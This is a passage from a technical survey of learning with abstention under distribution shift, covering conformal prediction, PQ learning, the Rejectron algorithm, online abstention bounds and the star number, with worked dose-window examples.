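A designer can get a guarantee without trusting the confidence numbers by setting aside labelled examples that the model did not train on. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a procedure by Geifman and El-Yaniv that ranks inputs by confidence and uses a binomial confidence interval to pick a threshold with a guaranteed limit on selective risk. Suppose 1,000 held-out inputs pass a threshold and 10 of the answers are wrong. The observed risk is 1%, and the 95% upper limit on the true risk is about 1.7%, so this threshold would meet a target of 2% but not one of 1.5%. A designer who tries many thresholds on the same examples needs a stricter limit for each, since one might pass by luck.

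Conformal prediction takes a different route and returns a *set* of possible answers. In the split version that Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, set out, the designer proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model on one part of the data and hold out n other labelled examples.
2. Give each held-out example a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the true label, so a high score means that the truth surprised the model.
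3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, and let Q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most Q.

The guarantee is

Pr(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the held-out examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of these n + 1 examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. With 99 held-out examples and α at 10%, Q is the 90th smallest score. The new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ties aside), so it falls among the lowest 90, and therefore at or below Q, with probability 90%.

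In the conformal literature, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the truth. Below, we call that share the "hit rate", because we already use "coverage" for the share of inputs that get an answer.

A predictor that outputs sets of labels can answer when the set holds a single label and refuse otherwise. The guarantee then limits wrong answers to a share α of all inputs, which is much weaker than a limit on selective risk. If α is 10% and only 20% of inputs produce a single label, half the answers could be wrong.

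None of these arguments depends on a model class, so they don't require realizability. The true label doesn't have to be a function of the input. Two patients with identical records may react differently to the same dose. No predictor that answers for such patients can always be right, but the conformal guarantee still holds. In the antibiotic case, a designer could see from held-out results at small doses that the thresholds agree on a wrong answer. A designer can test a unanimous predictor in the same way, but the assurance then comes from the test, not the proof.

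Both procedures use only the model's scores, so they work with any trained classifier, including networks too large for anyone to describe their candidate sets. They also let the designer choose the coverage. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60, and requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A predictor that assumes the threshold is 50 answers every request and errs on 5% of them on average, while the unanimity principle refuses to answer 20% of requests.

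### When the requests change

If that predictor uses its threshold of 50 and the true threshold is 58, it wrongly labels every dose from 50 up to 58 as harmful. When requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, its error rate is 8%, but an adversary who always sends 55 gets a wrong answer every time.

A simple bound covers the cases in between. Let P be the distribution of inputs in testing and Q their distribution in use. Let L be the largest factor by which any input is more likely in use than in testing, and let E be the set of inputs on which the model gives a wrong answer. Adding up over the inputs in E,

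Q(E) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ L · P(x) = L · P(E).

The error rate therefore rises at most L-fold, and the same argument works with densities when inputs vary continuously. An adversary who spreads requests evenly over the doses from 50 to 58 makes each of them 12.5 times as likely as before, which raises the error rate from 8% to 100%. This matches the bound exactly, so no better bound can hold without more information about the errors. For a model with an error rate of 0.1%, the bound guarantees nothing once L reaches 1,000.

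The bound counts errors as a share of all requests. Selective risk can rise faster, because coverage may fall at the same time. If r is the selective risk in testing, the risk in use is at most

L · r · (coverage in testing / coverage in use).

If the tested risk is 1%, L is 5, and coverage drops from 80% to 20%, the selective risk can reach 20%.

An attacker who controls part of the traffic can raise the overall error rate by no more than that share. If 5% of requests come from the attacker and the rest are typical, the rate can rise by at most five percentage points. That limit may be all the owner of a processor that guesses branches needs to know. It is of little use to a bank whose fraud detector has a low overall error rate but is wrong on every request from thieves.

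### Agents that search for the best option

In their talk, Liang and colleagues point out that even the extensions of classical learning theory require the test distribution to stay close to the training distribution. A program that picks the option with the highest predicted benefit can break this requirement even when there is no attacker.

Suppose a program uses a model to score 500 independently drawn treatment options, and the model errs on 1% of such options. On average, five scores will be wrong, and the chance that all 500 are right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

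Whether the program picks an incorrectly scored option depends on the kind of error. Underestimating an option makes the program less likely to pick it, even if it is good. If half the errors are overestimates large enough to beat every correctly scored option, the probability that the program picks an overestimated option from 500 is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 91.8%. An engineer who tests the model on random options would still measure an error rate of 1%.

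The same bound applies here. The chosen option can belong to a given group only if at least one of the k options does, and the probability that at least one does is at most k times the probability for a single draw. Comparing k options can therefore raise L to as much as k.

The program can limit the damage by picking at random from the 50 highest-scoring options out of 500. By the same calculation, no type of option then becomes more than ten times as likely as in a single draw, so a 1% error rate rises to at most 10%. However, the program will usually pass over the best option. Refusing low-confidence options also helps, but only if the overestimates come with low confidence.

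### What error-free tests can establish

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. An error-free test rules out, at the 95% confidence level, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The upper bound is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the 196 GeoQuery questions on which Khani and colleagues' predictor named the predicates without an error, the upper bound is about 1.5%. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free answers, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

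If some inputs could become up to L times as common in use as they were in testing, the number of error-free test answers required grows in proportion to L. For example, if L is 1,000, keeping errors in use below 1% requires a tested error rate below 0.001%. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 300,000 answers without an error.

The answers also have to be independent in the right sense. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted how long aircraft engines would last from simulated sensor records with many rows per engine. On new engines, conformal intervals calibrated on randomly chosen rows contained the true value less often than intervals calibrated on whole engines, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Rows from an engine in the training data are easier to predict than rows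 from a new one, so the calibration errors were too small. The new engines came from the same population, so distribution shift did not cause the gap.

### Measured results under changed conditions

The same benchmark measured what happens when conditions change. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 ways of producing 95% prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets, at three levels of difficulty. When they split the training and test data at random, the intervals from each of the four conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset.

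At the middle level, the test data was skewed towards one end of some physical variable, such as air temperature, but still overlapped the training data. Average hit rates fell only modestly, but for most methods the rate in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. On several datasets, this subgroup was the one furthest from the training data.

At the hardest level, the test data came from conditions with little or no precedent, such as concrete older than any in the training set or an air-quality sensor's first winter. The mean hit rate fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. One dataset covered the heating needs of buildings with different amounts of window glass. After training on buildings with up to 25% glazing, the tree-based methods (which split the data into groups and predict a fixed value for each) had hit rates of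 2% to 4% at 40% glazing. Two of them still predicted the average they had learned at 25% glazing, 22.8 kWh per square metre, when the true average was 25.4. Conformal calibration couldn't correct this, because it widens the intervals by an amount measured on data where the predictions were good.

It is hard to predict how far the hit rate will fall. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed eight classification tasks from one supply-chain database through COVID-19, with a target hit rate of 90%. The models were trained on data from before February 2020, calibrated on data from February to July, and tested on data from later months. The hit rate fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard statistical tests detected a change in all eight tasks but did not usefully indicate which ones would have large drops.

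Some shifts in the inputs raise the hit rate. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates an outcome that varies more as the input grows, calibrates intervals on evenly spread inputs, and then draws test inputs mostly from the low end. The hit rate rises from 90.0% to 94.6% because the intervals are wider than low inputs require.

An average can also hide poor results for particular groups. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that when the people, camera views or sensors in a recognition task changed, the average hit rate fell, and the rate for the weakest class fell faster, nearly to zero.

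These results mostly concern sets and intervals. Studies that measured refusals directly found that confidence stops separating right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images by dropping the least confident 10% of their predictions. The resulting gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the images became more corrupted, and for the most overconfident models, dropping those predictions lowered accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot saw the same trend with corrupted photographs and with tissue images from a different hospital system.

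Deliberate attacks have a similar effect. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) ran a standard suite of attacks on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers had been trained with three methods designed to resist small, malicious changes to an image. With risk held at 5%, they could answer only 26%, 23% and 18% of the attacked images. These figures are optimistic for a designer, because they come from curves drawn with the attacked images' true labels. A threshold set on clean images might let more errors through.

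The problem also affects language models. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) report that an attack lowered the hit rate on multiple-choice questions from 90% to 74%, and from 87% to 47% on a subgroup the attacker targeted.

### What defenders of the approach reply

None of this contradicts the conformal guarantee, which assumes exchangeable examples. The experimenters broke that assumption on purpose. Lawal and colleagues note that once test inputs lie outside the range of the calibration data, no method based on such data can guarantee its hit rate. As their air-quality sensor aged and the seasons changed, the relation between its readings and the true pollution level also changed. The worst-case guarantee of a predictor that follows the unanimity principle would not have protected against that change either.

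This defence is sound, but the operator still needs to know when the assumption has failed. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) argues that a falling hit rate can signal this failure. Its models for chronic kidney disease had a target hit rate of 90% but reached only 22% to 25% on patients from a different medical database, which shows that the new patients differ from the old. However, the hit rate can't be calculated until the patients' true diagnoses are known, and until then the predictions may look reassuring. One model returned a single diagnosis for every new patient and was wrong for roughly three quarters of them.

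Liang and colleagues propose a way to estimate a model's accuracy without labels. It requires three views of each input that are independent once the true answer is fixed. If predictions from the three views agree, the error rate is probably low, and if they disagree, it is high. Real inputs may not divide this neatly, and the talk ends with the question of whether the assumptions can be weakened.

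Another reply is to repair the model after the change. In Lee's study, retraining recovered 19 percentage points of hit rate, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates on new, unlabelled inputs, using the model's own predictions as stand-in labels. In its image experiments, this reduces the loss of coverage but makes the prediction sets larger.

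Several methods extend the guarantee to limited changes in the distribution. *C-GRPO* (2026) bounds the fall in the hit rate by the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For a language model calibrated on school mathematics, the hit rate stayed above the resulting lower bound on every other set of questions tried, including a hard science test. But when the two distributions barely overlap, the distance is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to zero, so staying above it shows little.

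Against attackers who can make only small changes to an input, Qian and Xing attack the calibration examples as well. If the calibration attack is as strong as the real one, the examples are exchangeable again. The designer has to guess the strength, but the method tolerates some error. For a target of 90%, the hit rate stays between 87% and 93% over a range of attack strengths. A stronger calibration attack moves this range upward without widening it. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) enlarges the sets to withstand changes up to a chosen size. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) keeps the ordinary sets but certifies how far their hit rate can fall for changes of any given size. The spammer's large coloured rectangle is a bigger change than these methods are designed to handle.

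Better training helps somewhat. Sournac and colleagues' method trains a network to keep both its answer and its confidence stable under attack. Its accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier trade-off, and it ranked errors better. The resulting models still misclassified more than 40% of attacked images before any refusals.

The remaining reply is to reweight the calibration data. If the designer knows how much more common each input has become, they can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The conformal guarantee then holds again, as long as the relation between inputs and outputs hasn't changed. For a 95% interval, the method refuses when the new input's weight exceeds 5% of the total, including its own, because the calibration data then contain too little information about inputs of this kind.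 With 190 calibration examples of average weight 1, it refuses any input whose weight is above 10.

Lawal and colleagues tested this method with weights estimated from the unlabelled test inputs. At the middle level of difficulty, its hit rate stayed near 95%. Using exact weights did not reduce refusals, so the refusals came from a shortage of relevant calibration examples and not from poor weight estimates. At the hardest level, it refused 85% of inputs on average, and 98% on the five datasets where every test input lay outside the training range. Even then, on the concrete data, where it answered only 3% of the test inputs (about eight per run), its intervals contained the truth for only 67% of those it answered.

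## The case for few errors against an adversary

Suppose a drug is harmful only within some unknown window of doses, and tests at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 all found it harmless. These results fit a harmful window between 50 and 60, one between 20 and 30, or no window at all. For any untested dose, some candidates predict "harmful" and others "harmless", so a predictor following the unanimity principle refuses to answer. A million more harmless results would not change this, because a narrow window could still lie in any gap between them.

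A designer might prefer a predictor that answers "harmless" and is occasionally wrong. Guarantees for typical inputs allow this, but they fail once somebody sends the same misjudged dose repeatedly. Another approach still assumes realizability and lets an adversary choose the inputs, but limits the adversary to causing a few errors.

### Errors on test inputs, refusals on ordinary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues call their version PQ learning. From n labelled examples with inputs from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from an arbitrary distribution Q, the learner returns a function h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. With f* for the true function, the learner has to keep two quantities small:

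- error rate on Q = Pr(x is in S and h(x) ≠ f*(x)), for x drawn from Q;
- refusal rate on P = Pr(x is not in S), for x drawn from P.

No learner can guarantee few refusals on Q, just as none can for injected inputs in a stream. If every training dose is 40 and every request is for 50, a learner required to answer half of the requests would have to guess.

A low refusal rate on P guarantees that the predictor rarely refuses familiar requests, because the bound on errors after a shift also applies to refusals. If inputs are at most L times as common in use as in training, refusals of those inputs make up a share of all requests that is at most L times the refusal rate on P. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier for edible mushrooms. Its training data cover 100 species in equal shares, and users send pictures of ten species in equal shares, one of them new. If the predictor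 refuses nothing on P, it can refuse only the new species, which makes up 10% of requests.

Seeing the whole batch lets the learner detect repeated requests, even though each looks ordinary on its own. In the window example, if 30 out of 100 requests are for a dose of 55, a wrong answer for that dose counts as 30 errors. A predictor that fixes its refusals beforehand must either refuse doses like 55, even for ordinary patients, or risk those repeated errors.

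Many programs can't wait for a batch of inputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that refusals can be useful even after the fact. For example, a website could run its offensive-image detector once a day, have people inspect the images it refuses to classify, and then block some of them.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes a tolerated error rate ε and works as follows:

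1. Choose a function h that fits every training example. Accept all inputs for now.
2. Among the candidates, find the function c that disagrees with h on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which they differ, including inputs outside the batch, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer h(x) for every input x that is still accepted.

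In the window example, let ε be 10% and let h label every dose harmless. Of the 100 requests in the batch, 30 are for a dose of 55, and the other 70 are spread over the ten gaps between the doses 0, 10, 20, ..., 100, with seven in each gap. Each candidate window must fit within one gap, since otherwise it would contain a dose that tested harmless. The candidate that differs most from h has a window covering all 37 requests between 50 and 60. This is more than 10% of the batch, so the algorithm refuses those requests. Any other window contains at most seven of the remaining requests, so the algorithm stops and answers "harmless" to all 63. Up to seven of these answers are wrong if the true window lies between 20 and 30, and none are wrong if it lies between 50 and 60.

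The limit on errors follows from the algorithm's stopping condition. When the algorithm stops, each candidate disagrees with h on accepted inputs that make up at most a fraction ε of the whole batch. The true function is one of the candidates, so the accepted inputs that h gets wrong also make up at most a fraction ε of the batch.

As with the unanimity principle, no step of the argument depends on where the test inputs came from. Rejectron uses no randomness, so an adversary can work out which inputs it would refuse in any batch, but the limit still holds.

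If ε is smaller than 1/n, Rejectron answers on exactly those inputs in the test batch where the unanimity principle would. A single disagreement is enough for it to continue, so it stops only when no candidate disagrees with h on any accepted test input. With a larger ε, it ignores disagreements that could cause only a few errors.

The limit on refusals depends on the training inputs being drawn at random. Rejectron never refuses a training input, because c and h both fit the training data. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a small number of functions from the model class determine the refused region. If such a simple region had a large probability under P, at least one of the n training inputs would almost certainly have fallen in it. The refusal rate is therefore at most of order d/(nε), apart from logarithmic factors, where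 d is the VC dimension. Halving ε, the tolerated error rate, doubles this limit.

A program that fits functions to data can do step 2, so the designer doesn't have to search the entire candidate set. The designer builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example and one copy of each accepted test input, and gives the test inputs the opposite labels from h. A function with the fewest errors on this dataset must fit all the training examples, because getting one wrong adds n + 1 errors, and matching the test labels can remove at most n. Among the functions that fit all the training examples, it disagrees with h on as many accepted test inputs as possible.

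This works only if the program finds the function with the fewest errors, and finding it is NP-hard even for many simple classes. In practice, a designer would use approximate training methods, such as those for neural networks. If such a method misses a candidate that disagrees with h on many inputs, the algorithm may stop too early, and the proof no longer applies.

### What the bound is worth

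Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the refusal rate on P is at most ε* and the error rate on Q is at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For a VC dimension of 10, a million labelled examples, a million test inputs and 95% confidence, ε* is about 3.4%. The predictor refuses at most 3.4% of ordinary inputs and is wrong on at most 6.8% of new draws from Q. A separate theorem limits both the errors in the test batch and the refusals of the original, ordinary inputs to about 2.0%, even when an adversary has replaced any of the batch's inputs after seeing h.

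These numbers are large for a modest class and a lot of data. In a batch of a million, 2.0% is about 20,000 wrong answers. Reducing ε* to 1% would take about 14 million labelled examples. The error rate counts errors as a share of all requests, including refused ones, so a predictor that refuses 90% of the requests from Q could be wrong on 68% of those it answers.

The guarantee therefore limits the total number of errors but doesn't assure a user that any single answer is correct. Suppose someone asks only about a dose of 25, and the harmful window includes 25. The answer "harmless" is then wrong, but the guarantee still holds because this is one of the errors it allows.

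A better algorithm can't remove the square root. To prove this, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a case that is hard for every learner. With d = 10 and n = 1 million, the case has 8 million possible inputs, all equally likely under P. Exactly ten inputs are harmful, and they lie at random among the first 8,944, which are the only inputs Q produces. With probability at least one half, the training data miss at least half of those 8,944 inputs and at least five of the harmful ones.

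The learner can't tell the unseen inputs apart. If it refuses them, it refuses at least 4,472 of the 8 million inputs in P, or 0.056%. If it answers "harmless", it is wrong on at least 5 of the 8,944 inputs in Q, also 0.056%. Answering "harmful" would be far worse. Knowing Q exactly doesn't help, because what the learner lacks is labels.

The upper and lower bounds both shrink in proportion to √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, so four times as much data roughly halves the guaranteed rates. For these values of d and n, the upper bounds add up to about 10%, while the lower bound on the average sum of the two rates is about 0.03%, so a learner may be able to achieve rates far below the guarantee.

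### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the idea on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters, with 56,000 images for training. Half of the 48,000 test images were ordinary letters. For the other half, an adversary took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing the brightness of a single pixel slightly in each copy. In a second test, capital letters replaced these copies.

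The experiment used the simplest form of a Rejectron variant that ignores the training labels. A classifier learned to distinguish training images from test images, and the predictor refused any image that looked too much like a test image. With a suitable threshold, it refused few ordinary letters, and its answers had a low error rate in both tests.

For comparison, the researchers ran SelectiveNet, a leading method for training networks that can refuse to answer. Its training does not use the test inputs. Its error rate was only 0.81% on the test with capitals, but on the adversarial test it refused 24% and had an error rate of 76.8%. Half the images in the adversarial test are ordinary letters, so an error rate this high presumably covers only the copied letters.

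This shows clearly how much a repeated error can hurt a method that has no access to the test batch. It is weaker evidence that the defence would work against real attackers. Thousands of nearly identical images are easy to distinguish from the training data, and a spammer who varied them more would be harder to catch. The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to the defence as tested, because it covers the full algorithms with an exact search, and the experiment used neither.

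### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A program that has to reply immediately can't inspect a batch of inputs first, and Goel and colleagues don't require it to. In their stream of T inputs, a refusal counts against the learner only if the input was an ordinary one. The learner has to judge each input without knowing which earlier ones an adversary injected, but it gets the true label after each round and can learn from its errors.

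For the window example, one of their strategies compares the labels of the nearest earlier doses on each side of the new one. If the labels match, the predictor gives that label. If they differ, or if one side has no earlier dose, it refuses. It makes at most one error, because it can be wrong only when a dose between two harmless ones turns out to be harmful, and the first harmful dose shows roughly where the window is. The number of refusals on ordinary inputs grows only with the logarithm of T. A predictor that follows the unanimity principle avoids that single error by refusing every new dose until a harmful one appears, which may never happen.

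Extending this to every class of finite VC dimension is much harder. Goel and colleagues solve the problem for a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Even with this knowledge, the learner can't simply replace the model class with a finite list of functions, one of which agrees with the true function on almost all ordinary inputs, and use a standard method for finite classes. The function on the list may still be wrong on rare inputs, and an adversary can inject exactly those. The true function is then missing from the list, so the method's guarantee fails.

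Their algorithm instead uses the distribution to measure how much the learner still doesn't know. The shattering probability ρₖ is the chance that the remaining candidates can label k fresh ordinary inputs in all 2ᵏ possible ways. It is the chance that an ordinary input lies in the disagreement region when k = 1, and it is zero when k is larger than the VC dimension d.

The algorithm starts at level k = d and does the following in each round:

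1. Split the candidates into those that label the new input 0 and those that label it 1, and compute ρₖ for each group.
2. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρₖ, refuse. Otherwise, give the label of the group with the larger value.
3. When the true label arrives, drop every candidate that got it wrong.
4. If ρₖ is now at most T⁻ᵏ, move down to level k − 1.

After level 1, it follows the unanimity principle for the remaining rounds.

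Suppose again that the classifiers are windows, with ordinary doses spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no results yet. The VC dimension is 2, and windows can label any two different doses in all four ways, so ρ₂ is 1. Suppose the first request is for 55. Windows that contain 55 can label two other doses in all four ways only if the doses lie on opposite sides of 55, which has a probability of 49.5%. Windows that avoid 55 can do so only if both doses lie on the same side, which has a probability of 50.5%. Both probabilities are below 60%, so the algorithm answers. It chooses "harmless" because the probability is higher for windows that avoid 55. It keeps answering "harmless" in the same way until a harmful dose turns up.

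After an error, only the group with the smaller value remains, and the algorithm answers only when that value is below 60% of ρₖ. Each error at level k therefore cuts ρₖ by more than 40%. Since ρₖ starts at 1 or less and the level ends once ρₖ reaches T⁻ᵏ, the algorithm makes at most about 2k ln T errors at that level. Adding up the levels gives a bound of roughly d² log T errors in total.

The algorithm rarely refuses an ordinary input. It refuses x only if both groups keep at least 60% of ρₖ. These shares add up to at least 120%, so there must be many sets of k inputs that both groups can label in every way. Add x to such a set, and the candidates can label all k + 1 inputs in every way. But the algorithm moves down to level k only after such sets of k + 1 inputs have become very rare. At level d, they don't exist at all. At lower levels, the probability of refusing an ordinary input is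 at most

5ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ ≤ 5/T,

which allows an average of five wrongful refusals per level over T rounds. Goel and colleagues state the totals as at most d² log T errors and 6d wrongful refusals on average, however many inputs the adversary injects.

With a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds, the limits are about 1,400 errors and 60 wrongful refusals. Doubling the stream to two million rounds adds about 70 errors to the limit, whereas Rejectron's limit is a fixed share of each batch and would double. The same guarantees hold under censored feedback, where the learner never receives the labels of inputs it refused. Stricter thresholds give the algorithm a 95% chance of never refusing an ordinary input in a million rounds, but they raise the limit on errors to about 2,200.

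Again, no single answer is guaranteed to be correct. The adversary can decide when most of the errors happen, and they could all fall on the first day or on the same patient. In a program that makes millions of low-stakes decisions, 1,400 errors may not matter, but any one of them could be fatal in a system that recommends doses.

Knowing the distribution of ordinary inputs is also a demanding requirement. A hospital doesn't know the exact distribution of its future patients, and the shattering probabilities must be known accurately enough to compare with thresholds as small as T⁻ᵏ. When the distribution is unknown, Goel and colleagues have weaker bounds, and only for special classes. They suspect, but don't prove, that the number of errors need only grow in proportion to d, not d².

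### A fixed price for refusals

Refusing injected inputs does harm if people have to review whatever the predictor refuses, because a spammer can overwhelm them with unusual images. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead use Chow's loss, which is 1 for each error and a fixed α for each refusal, no matter who sent the input.

As in PQ learning, the learner sees a batch of n test inputs. It fits a function h to the training data and then picks the set A of inputs to refuse by asking how bad things could get if each candidate g were the truth. It chooses A to minimize

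the largest value, over all candidates g, of (α × size of A + number of answered inputs on which g and h differ) / n.

This expression contains no unknowns. The learner doesn't need to know P, Q or the true function to compute it.

In the batch with 30 requests for 55 and seven more in each gap, suppose a refusal counts as 0.2 of an error. Answering everything risks 37 errors, and refusing everything counts as 20. The best choice is to refuse the 30 requests for 55 and answer the rest. The refusals then count as 6 errors and the answers add at most 7, for a total of at most 13. If a refusal counts as only 0.05 of an error, refusing all 100 requests counts as 5, so the rule refuses them all. With a small enough penalty for refusing, the rule therefore behaves like the unanimity principle.

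To see what this guarantees, suppose an adversary replaces some inputs in an ordinary batch. A learner that knew which ones could refuse exactly those and pay α for each. The rule considers every possible set of refusals, including this one, so the worst case for its own choice can be no higher. Since the true function is a candidate, the actual cost can't exceed that worst case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per input is therefore at most

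α × (share of inputs the adversary replaced) + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

With d = 10, a million examples and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.042%. If a refusal counts a tenth as much as an error and the adversary replaces 5% of the batch, the limit on the total loss is 0.54%, or about 5,400 wrong answers in a million if all of the loss came from errors.

The second term shrinks in proportion to d/n, although Goldwasser and colleagues proved that PQ learning can't do better than √(d/n). The two results are consistent because Kalai and Kanade count refusals only on the inputs that arrive. In the hard case with 8 million inputs, P and Q barely overlap, so Kalai and Kanade's guarantee allows the learner to refuse the entire batch, at a loss of α per input. PQ learning also requires few refusals on P, which forces the higher rate. When the test inputs do come from P, the rule's caution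 adds almost nothing to its loss, whereas the guarantee for PQ learning still allows error and refusal rates in the percent range.

Kalai and Kanade also cover milder shifts. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in training, the learner can answer every input, and its average loss is at most k times the second term. Refusing every input that has become more common would then be wasteful. For linear regression, where outputs are numbers, they give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. For classification, the method again depends on a program that finds the function with the fewest errors.

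### Refusing a whole batch

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a much coarser form of refusal, in which the learner can reject the test distribution Q as a whole but cannot refuse individual inputs. If it accepts Q, it must return a function whose error rate on Q is at most ε. If Q equals the training distribution P, it must accept with high probability.

One way to do this is to start with a function that fits the training data, such as the threshold at 50 in the first dose example. With enough training data, the true threshold is probably close to 50, in the sense that few ordinary doses lie between the two. The learner can work out which doses some nearby threshold would label differently. It accepts the test set if at most a fraction ε/2 of the test inputs fall in this range. Otherwise, it may reject everything.

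If the learner accepts a batch, it answers every request, and at most a share ε of the answers is wrong. But a few odd inputs can make it reject the whole batch. In the window example with ε at 10%, a learner that has to answer all 100 requests or none must reject them all, since 37 answers could be wrong. An attacker can shut down the service this way. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that earlier algorithms could reject a test distribution after even a tiny shift. Its tolerant version requires the learner to accept whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most some chosen θ. This protects against an attacker who controls only a small part of the traffic.

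Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting a whole distribution is computationally equivalent to picking out suspicious inputs one by one when the learner can assume nothing about P, even though rejecting everything sounds much easier. They show how to turn any efficient algorithm that rejects whole distributions into an efficient PQ learner.

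The idea is that a rejection carries information. The learner must accept when Q equals P, so if it rejects, it has detected a difference between them. If it used m inputs to do so, then some test based on a single input must also detect the difference, though only with a slight advantage, of order 1/m. Klivans and colleagues combine many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions of three types:

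- regions where the original algorithm accepts, so the new learner uses the function it returns;
- regions that contain far more of Q than of P, so the new learner refuses there, at little cost in ordinary inputs;
- regions that contain far more of P than of Q, so the new learner can give any answer there, since few requests from Q are affected.

PQ learning was already known to be hard for halfspaces, the rules that label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. An efficient algorithm for it would solve a problem that has been open for decades, so one is unlikely to be found soon. Because of this equivalence, the same is now true for learners that reject whole distributions. Rejectron avoids the difficulty only by assuming a program that finds the function with the fewest errors.

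One solution is to assume that P has a convenient shape, such as a normal distribution. Klivans and colleagues instead let the learner, before it sees the test inputs, request labels for inputs it chooses. With these queries, their PQ learner for halfspaces is efficient and needs no assumptions about P or Q. For a drug, each query would be a new trial at a dose the learner picks.

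## How much a predictor that is never wrong must refuse

If a predictor must never be wrong, the share of ordinary inputs it refuses depends mostly on the model class. Out of a million inputs, it may refuse about 28 or nearly all. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no error-free rule can answer more often than one that follows the unanimity principle, so a cleverer algorithm can't reduce this number.

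### Early attempts at zero errors

Rivest and Sloan's *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988) describes how to teach a program a complicated rule in a series of lessons. A teacher breaks the rule into parts, one for each gate in a logic circuit, and the program learns each part from random labelled examples. An error in one lesson could cause errors in every later lesson that builds on it. The paper calls learning *reliable* if the program is never wrong when it answers, and *probably useful* if, with high probability, it refuses only a small share of random inputs.

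Without a teacher, a predictor can need an enormous number of examples to become useful. Kivinen (1990), in *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions*, studied inputs spread evenly over their range, and even then the number stays high for some simple classes, such as rectangles and their higher-dimensional versions. For example, suppose a mixture of 20 ingredients is harmful only if the dose of every ingredient lies within its own unknown window, and each window covers half the range. A random mixture is harmful with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. As with the single window in the previous section, an error-free predictor has to refuse every untested mixture until a harmful one turns up. This takes about a million examples on average, and each extra ingredient doubles that number. A predictor that always answers "harmless" would be wrong about once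 in a million requests.

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed an even stricter model in 2008, called "knows what it knows". The learner may answer only when it is certain, an adversary may choose every input, and every refusal counts. Goel and colleagues note that the number of refusals can then be as large as the number of possible inputs. Suppose doses are whole numbers, 40 was harmless, 60 was harmful, and the true threshold is 60. An adversary who asks about 41, 42 and so on up to 59 gets 19 refusals, because each result rules out only one more threshold. If doses can take any value, the refusals can continue forever.

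Some classes require few refusals even under these rules. Khani and colleagues' linear-system predictor answers any question that is a combination of earlier ones. If it learns the right output after each refusal, every refused question adds an independent equation. A vocabulary of 50 words allows at most 50 independent equations, so the predictor refuses at most 50 questions, however they are chosen.

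### The star number

When only refusals of ordinary inputs count, the price of zero errors depends on the star number. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, introduced it for a related problem, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The star number is the largest s for which there are inputs x₁, ..., xₛ and functions h₀, h₁, ..., hₛ in the model class such that, among these inputs,

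hᵢ differs from h₀ on xᵢ and nowhere else.

For each input in such a set, some function in the class changes that input's label and no other label in the set. If such sets exist in every size, the star number is infinite.

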